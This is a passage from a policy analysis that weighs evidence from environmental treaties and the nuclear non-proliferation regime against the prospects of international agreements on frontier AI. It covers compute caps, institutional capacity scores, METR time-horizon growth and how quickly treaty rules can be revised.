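Belfield planned for an International AI Agency to grow out of such a network in five phases. By mid-2026 the institutes were roughly in the second phase, developing the network, and had not yet agreed on safeguards that an agency could monitor. The table compares Belfield's proposed agency with the one that the September appeal asks states to consider.

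| Part of capacity | Network of AI institutes | Agency in the September appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Members agree on guidance, which binds nobody | Undecided |
| Power | Includes the United States but not China | Neither the United States nor China has signed |
| Administration | National institutes with technical staff | Would need its own staff and inspectors |
| Depth of rules | Advice on how to test models | Standards, with checks on compliance |
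| Revision | Members can rewrite the guidance whenever they agree | Undecided |

The network is strongest at producing shared knowledge. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, a regime's contribution to knowledge had an average partial correlation of 0.59 with behaviour change, higher than any figure in the first table. But those regimes usually had rules for the knowledge to inform, and the network has none. The network's tests also can't reassure either of the two main rivals about the other, because China isn't a member.

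Later researchers have tried to turn capacity into a formula. Adipudi and Kim (2024), in *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, treat it as proportional to

(M + B) × (1 + m + j + p + q + f)

M is the members' share of world GDP and B is the budget, scaled from 0 to 1. The next four terms stand for a scientific body, a secretariat, a system for exchanging information and a way of dealing with non-compliance. Each is 1 if the regime has that feature and 0 if it does not. The last term, f, is 1 if the regime has a conference of the parties and 1.5 if the treaty also provides for amendments. A regime with the maximum budget score and all of these features gets 6.5 in the second bracket. With the same members and budget, a body that only did research and exchanged information would get 3, which gives it less than half the capacity.

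The weights are assumed rather than measured, and some are odd. The climate convention's budget of $31 million counts as 0.00017, so money hardly affects the result. An agreement without the United States, such as the biodiversity convention, gets 0.71 for membership. For AI, that score would greatly understate the effect of US absence, because the United States has a much larger share of frontier development than of world GDP. The formula is best used as a checklist, and the AI bodies still lack two items on it: a compliance mechanism and a conference that can change binding rules.

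### Revising rules while AI improves

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

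The table applies that rate to the ozone regime's procedures. The last column uses the earlier assumption that the compute needed for a given capability halves each year.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in AI time horizons meanwhile | Compute then needed for what took 100 units at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, from adoption to taking effect | 8 months | About 5-fold | 63 |
| Adjustment, including six months' notice | 14 months | About 15-fold | 45 |
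| Kigali Amendment, from adoption to taking effect | 26 months | About 160-fold | 22 |

At this rate, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, while an adjustment went through, and to about two working years during an amendment. Neither figure accounts for the time needed to assess the evidence and negotiate.

The doubling time seems fairly solid as a measure of performance on these tasks. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the estimate moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. Within that range, the time horizon would grow between about 12-fold and 20-fold during a 14-month adjustment. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a possible bias from using stronger testers on harder tasks remains unchecked.

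The evidence that everyday work shows the same growth is weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Regulators still have to worry about what models can do in favourable conditions, because someone trying to misuse a model will look for those conditions.

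A longer horizon also does not translate directly into danger. The relevant column of the table depends on the agreement. A compute cap mainly has to keep up with better algorithms, so a delay of 14 months would call for a safety margin of more than twofold. Safety standards are harder to keep current, because a list of tests written for models that work alone for a day may miss what matters in models that work alone for ten weeks.

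Parties could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on changes in advance. For example, a cap could fall by half every year unless a majority voted to stop it, so governments that wanted tighter limits would no longer need a majority to get them. MARPOL works partly this way, since amendments to its annexes usually take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant shipping, object in time. But a reluctant government would see the effect of such a rule before signing and might demand a looser cap in return.

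An AI safety agreement could also let a technical committee change tests and thresholds within bounds set by governments. Staff of the national institutes that already examine new models would be obvious candidates for the committee. Changes made this way would be quicker than any adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but governments would have to give the committee some control over a technology they regard as vital to their security.

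The environmental databases are little help in predicting when rules will fall behind. Breitmeier and colleagues tested whether their main factors could explain changes within a regime from one period to the next. The model predicted most of the improvements in behaviour and compliance, but it missed every decline that occurred and predicted others that did not.

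## How far the environmental evidence carries over to AI

Predicting the prospects of AI agreements from the record of environmental treaties requires an argument in four steps:

1. Certain features of problems and treaties explain why some environmental regimes succeeded and others did not.
2. These features work through mechanisms that are not peculiar to the environment.
3. Researchers can rate AI agreements on the same features.
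4. The environmental record therefore predicts how well AI agreements would work.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that AI has no important feature missing from the researchers' list.

### Whether the features explain success

Mitchell called Underdal's comparison of the Oslo-Seattle cases "pathbreaking" and argued that neither case studies nor game theory could show convincingly which institutional arrangements work better. Comparisons like Underdal's found, for example, that good knowledge of the problem was associated with success in both databases, while conflicting interests had a weaker and less certain effect.

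Breitmeier and colleagues tested how much the features explain by using them to predict results in the International Regimes Database, with each result classed as high or low. Using only uncertainty, malignancy, the voting rule and the distribution of power, their model correctly predicted 73 per cent of the codings on compliance and 63 per cent on change in the problem, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. Adding the depth of the rules and other features raised the best scores to 88 and 81 per cent.

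These scores overstate how well the models predict, because the researchers tested each model on the same cases they had used to fit it. A model with about six conditions and 70 codings can match many results by chance. It would probably do worse on a regime outside those cases, and an AI agreement would be a new kind of regime.

### Whether the mechanisms are general

Some of the mechanisms clearly apply outside the environment. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments were protecting a few euros rather than an ecosystem, and they also failed to cooperate when the threshold was uncertain. A violation that lasts for years is easier to catch than one that lasts for hours, whether it involves a tanker or a data centre.

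Breitmeier and colleagues warn that findings from one policy field may not apply to another. They cite the political scientist Beth Simmons, whose work on human rights shows the limits of collective action models, in which each state is tempted to leave the effort to others. These models have a fairly strong record on the environment and trade, but are much less useful for human rights, where other governments have little reason to punish a violation. AI is closer to trade in this respect, because a government that allows a forbidden training run endangers its rivals, and they can respond by resuming their own training.

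Cutting sulphur helps even if other countries do nothing, so environmental regimes could begin with a few willing states and do some good before the rest joined. Restraint on AI may not help unless other countries join. Baker and colleagues point out that with some AI risks, a state that complies alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger, since a careless rival could still cause a disaster. A cap on training compute might therefore achieve little before the main rival joined.

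Research may also affect governments differently in AI than it did with pollution. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain when it came to believe that its own forests were dying, and learning what acid rain could do gave nobody a reason to want more of it. Research on AI could change a government's mind in the same way, but it could also reveal a capability that the government wants.

### Rating AI on the researchers' own scales

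The *Oslo/Seattle Project Codebook* (1996) contains the coders' scales, so anyone can apply them to AI. A problem scores 3 for malignancy if it consists mainly of externalities, meaning costs that one state's activity imposes on others, and 4 if it has a "significant element of competition". This definition supports the earlier rating of 4 for a compute cap.

The coders rated malignancy both on the merits of the problem and as the parties saw it at the time. Breitmeier and colleagues' article describes the rating based on the parties' view, but the Oslo-Seattle Project's database notes show that the regressions used the rating on the merits. The two ratings may have been close for acid rain, but they could be far apart for AI because governments and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. A coder rating AI on the merits would have to decide who was right.

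The uncertainty scale could place loss of control over AI among the better-understood problems, which hardly anyone who works on it would accept. The scale gives its highest score to problems where people understand neither the causes nor the facts. For the regressions, the researchers divided the scale in two, and a problem with well-documented facts but poorly understood causes fell in the low-uncertainty half. Loss of control could fit that description, because evaluators can measure what current AI models do on many tests without being able to explain why they do it.

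Institutional capacity is easier to score but harder to interpret. In the 2011 comparison, a regime received one or two points on each of four items. A total of 4 or 5 counted as low capacity, and 6 to 8 as high. The table applies this scoring to the US-China incident channel.

| Item | What earns two points | US-China incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Majority voting | 1 |
| Secretariat | Staff who mediate or promote solutions | 1 |
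| Chairs | Chairs who mediate or promote solutions | 1 or 2 |
| Fast-track options | For example, informal instruments in place of a treaty | 2, arguably |

The channel scores 5 or 6, so one energetic chair could move it from low to high capacity. The index gives no points for inspectors, technical staff or money, all of which an AI agency would need. Researchers can rate AI agreements on the features the index does cover, but the ratings may leave out what matters most for AI.

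### Odds of 19 to 1 and 1 to 8

The Oslo-Seattle figures mentioned earlier are the closest this literature comes to a forecast. Underdal, quoted by Breitmeier and colleagues, put the odds of success at 19 to 1 in the best conditions and 1 to 8 in the worst, or chances of 95 and 11 per cent. Success meant a "significant" or "major" improvement in behaviour. The codebook defines a significant improvement as "not truly major", so even the 95 per cent is not the chance of solving the problem.

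A compute cap may have a better than 11 per cent chance of working. The problem is malign and uncertain and the existing AI bodies are weak, but governments might create a strong agency to run the cap. Underdal's two published figures do not show how much that would help, because the odds differ by a factor of 152 that combines the effects of capacity, malignancy and uncertainty. The figures are compatible with high capacity only doubling the odds, which would give a strong agency facing the same problem odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. They are also compatible with high capacity multiplying the odds by 20, which would give the agency a 71 per cent chance.

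The figures are also much less precise than they look. The 37 usable cases came from only 14 regimes. A simple count could produce odds of 19 to 1 only if at least 20 cases had the favourable combination, but one part of the later analysis had only 12 non-malign cases of any kind, so the odds probably come from a statistical model. Even if all 12 had succeeded, the true success rate for such cases could be as low as about 74 per cent. As a count, odds of 1 to 8 would mean one success in nine cases, which is consistent with any rate from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent. Both calculations treat the cases as independent, so they understate the uncertainty.

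The inputs were expert judgements, and the coders generally knew how each regime had turned out. An overall verdict on a regime can also obscure the part that worked. The summary of the project's book, *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* by Miles, Andresen and colleagues, lists the regime on oil pollution from ships among the failures. Captains did ignore the discharge limits, but nearly all shipowners installed the equipment that MARPOL required. Someone who designed an AI agreement from the verdicts alone would miss this difference in compliance, which is one of the most useful lessons in the record.

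### Treaties that states never signed

Both databases consist of regimes based on legally binding agreements between states. They leave out problems on which negotiations failed. Before the 1992 Rio summit, for example, many governments wanted a convention on forests, but they could agree only on a non-binding statement of principles. The databases also leave out arrangements that were never based on a binding agreement, and the US-China channel, the White House accord and the network of AI institutes are all of this kind. Of the AI agreements made so far, only the Council of Europe's convention might qualify.

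Underdal's odds apply only after a treaty exists. If the United States and China had a 10 per cent chance of signing a binding compute cap within five years, and a signed cap had an 11 per cent chance of working, the chance of a working cap would be about 1 per cent. If the chance of signing were 50 per cent, the chance of a working cap would be about 5.5 per cent. The chance of signing matters as much as the chance that a signed cap works, but the databases contain no data for estimating the chance of signing.

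Selection also affects the 11 per cent figure. Malign problems usually discourage states from negotiating, so those that did lead to treaties probably had something in their favour, such as a small number of parties or a recent disaster. A typical malign problem therefore has worse prospects than those in the sample. However, a compute cap signed by both the United States and China would also be unusual. If a frightening accident had led them to negotiate, the same fear might help to keep them in the agreement. The record is therefore better evidence of whether a signed cap would work than of whether one is likely to be signed.

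### Regimes that get worse

Forecasters also need to know whether an effective regime will stay effective, but the model that Breitmeier and colleagues used predicted none of the declines in effectiveness. It was based on the assumption that a regime becomes more effective when its conditions improve and less effective when they get worse.

In the Oslo-Seattle cases, this rule identified 72 per cent of the improvements in behaviour, and 89 per cent of the improvements it predicted happened. In the International Regimes Database, it identified 80 per cent of the improvements in compliance, but it predicted improvement so often that only 41 per cent of the predicted improvements happened.

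The model may have missed the declines because the data contain so few of them. The researchers tested four measures of success, and regimes declined between one period and the next on only one, their contribution to changing the problem, and only in the larger database. Nobody can learn much from so few examples about what makes an international agreement fall apart.

Some well-known setbacks also came too late for the Oslo-Seattle project to include, since it drew up its codebook in 1996. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, and illegal CFC-11 production began at about the same time. Zaelke notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* that the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on January 27, 2026.

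An AI agreement is particularly at risk of becoming less effective over time because better algorithms can weaken a compute cap even if every party complies. Good results in the first two years would therefore be poor evidence of how well the agreement would work in the fifth.

### How the non-proliferation regime was rated

Many people would look to arms control before environmental treaties for lessons about AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The other parties promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections, and they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

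The Oslo-Seattle sample included the non-proliferation regime, and Miles wrote its chapter, which covers 1945 to 1995. In the book's summary, Miles and colleagues class four regimes as effective, four as mixed and five as ineffective, but omit non-proliferation. Its chapter comes straight after the four mixed cases and before the ineffective ones, so they probably considered it mixed. That would rank it with the acid rain regime and below the ozone regime. This is weak evidence that the same scales can describe a security treaty, though a single case cannot show that the same causes were at work.

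Other assessments of the non-proliferation regime are also mixed. An article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences lists serious weaknesses, including states that never joined, but notes that nuclear weapons have spread fairly slowly since 1945. *Assessing the Institution of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2010) describes the regime as relatively effective during the Cold War and in crisis afterwards. It attributes the crisis to terrorists and other non-state actors, wider supply chains and the rise of more great powers, all of which have been present in AI from the start.

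It is no easier to tell what states would have done without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) than without an environmental treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* gives the example of South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons in 1991, just before it joined. The treaty formalized that decision, but the main motive seems to have been the white minority government's wish to get rid of the weapons before it handed over power. South Africa's disarmament coincided with joining the treaty, much as falling emissions coincided with ratification in some countries that signed the sulphur protocol.

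Using data on violations of the non-proliferation regime, Kaplow (2014) found strong statistical support for the idea that states' compliance depends on the regime's track record. A new AI agreement would have no track record to draw on. If the same is true of AI, failing to respond to an early violation could do more harm than the violation itself, because it would make other states less willing to comply.

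### The case for looking to security treaties

The parties to security treaties are military rivals who expect each other to cheat, and a secret violation could leave the others at a disadvantage they cannot easily reverse. Environmental negotiators seldom had to plan for these conditions, which make AI a more malign problem than pollution. Baker and colleagues argue that the history of arms control shows that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate. They add that deep and fairly quick cooperation followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

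Arms control also shows what rivals will accept when they are frightened enough. Finke argues that states accepted IAEA inspections, which gave an international body unprecedented control, because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments willing to sign a compute cap would see AI similarly. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed such fears about AI, so the assumption currently fails for the United States, whose agreement matters most.

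Security treaties are also a better guide to inspections than environmental treaties. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a state has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate, and few environmental treaties allow anything similar. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. That is a more relevant warning for an unverified AI agreement than anything in the ozone regime.

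A leader and a follower in AI could easily disagree about whether the leader should give up its advantage before or after controls are working, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, AI Safety Fundamentals' compilation for people studying AI governance, includes work on early attempts to control nuclear technology, especially from 1943 to 1951. In 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

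### The case for the environmental record

Environmental treaties far outnumber arms control treaties, and their results are easier to measure. Researchers can compare emissions across countries and years, but they have no such record of decisions not to build a bomb. They have also compared different rules within one environmental regime, which is how Mitchell could separate the effect of equipment requirements from everything else about the tanker trade. None of the security treaties in Hoffman and colleagues' synthesis had an enforcement mechanism, so they are little help in choosing one.

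Environmental treaties also restrict private companies, as an AI agreement would. The companies that train frontier models sell them to customers, so limits would reduce profits and investment, and the companies would lobby against the limits, as the British electricity company did over acid rain. Nuclear missiles, by contrast, belong to governments, which cannot sell them on an open market and save money by building fewer. Arms control offers little evidence about how to pay for new equipment, set technical standards for an industry, or keep production from moving abroad.

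Security treaties are therefore the better guide to whether the United States and China would accept a compute cap and how intrusive the inspections would have to be. The environmental record is more useful for designing rules that companies will follow, bringing in smaller countries and revising technical limits. A compute cap raises both sets of questions. Safeguards against misuse mainly involve rules for companies, so the environmental evidence is more relevant to them.

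### Writers who have made the comparison

Several writers have compared AI with climate change or the ozone layer, and most treat the comparison as useful but incomplete. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* notes that the costs of acting fall unevenly on different countries in both fields. But it warns that the United States and China may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate, because each fears giving the other an advantage.

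According to the same article, most experts who compare the two fields want a body like the IPCC, not a treaty. The environmental record supports creating such a body but suggests that it will not be enough. Governments already have the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel, but there are no international limits on frontier AI for their findings to inform. The article also credits the Paris Agreement's voluntary pledges with encouraging broad participation. Broad participation is worth less for AI, because pledges from 190 countries would hardly matter if the two countries with the leading developers made none.

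*Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI with climate change partly because harm from both may grow faster than institutions can learn. It reports that a United Nations University institute also thinks AI governance can learn from the mechanisms built for climate action. Climate change may be the environmental problem that most resembles AI, but those mechanisms are a doubtful model because the Kyoto Protocol seems to have achieved little and other environmental treaties have worked better.

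The ozone regime worked better, partly because its problem was easier. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* lists the advantages: a specific set of chemicals, a limited number of companies and safer replacements. The regime's lessons therefore carry over only partly, even to climate change. Frontier AI also involves a small number of companies, but it has no safer replacement. Researchers would need to find a way to build systems that are just as capable but safe. That would make an agreement much easier to reach, just as DuPont's substitutes made it easier to give up CFCs.

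The Stimson Center suggests applying the ozone regime's combination of incentives and penalties to cyberspace, which is closer to AI than the climate is. But a trade ban needs a known target, and governments often cannot prove quickly who carried out a cyberattack. An AI agreement would have the same problem with a model of unknown origin.

The newsletter *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how many people in climate politics misjudged China as a delayer or a wrecker. China refused binding targets for years, but it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. According to the newsletter, people make a similar argument about China in discussions of AI. China's climate record is a good reason not to treat any country as a permanent laggard. But China could profit by selling solar panels, and no comparable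 export industry would reward it for training smaller models.

### Which findings carry over

The table sorts the main findings by how well they would hold for an agreement on frontier AI.

| Finding from environmental treaties | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests make success harder | In part | The logic is general, but AI adds military rivalry |
| Good knowledge of the problem goes with success | In part | Tests can inform rules on misuse, but not yet on loss of control |
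| Companies obey rules that inspectors can easily check | Yes | Large data centres and new chips are hard to hide |
| Measurements from abroad expose secret violations | No | AI training leaves no trace in the air |
| Money brings in states that face modest, known costs | Yes, for smaller states | Inspection and registration are cheap |
| Trade bans make it costly to stay outside | In part | They would press states without chips, but hardly the United States or China |
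| Deep rules do better than very shallow ones | In part | The logic is general, but AI rules go out of date faster |
| Parties can tighten limits without a new treaty | In part | The procedure would work, but eight months is slow for AI |
| The odds of success range from 1 to 8 up to 19 to 1 | No | There were few cases, and all were treaties that states had signed |
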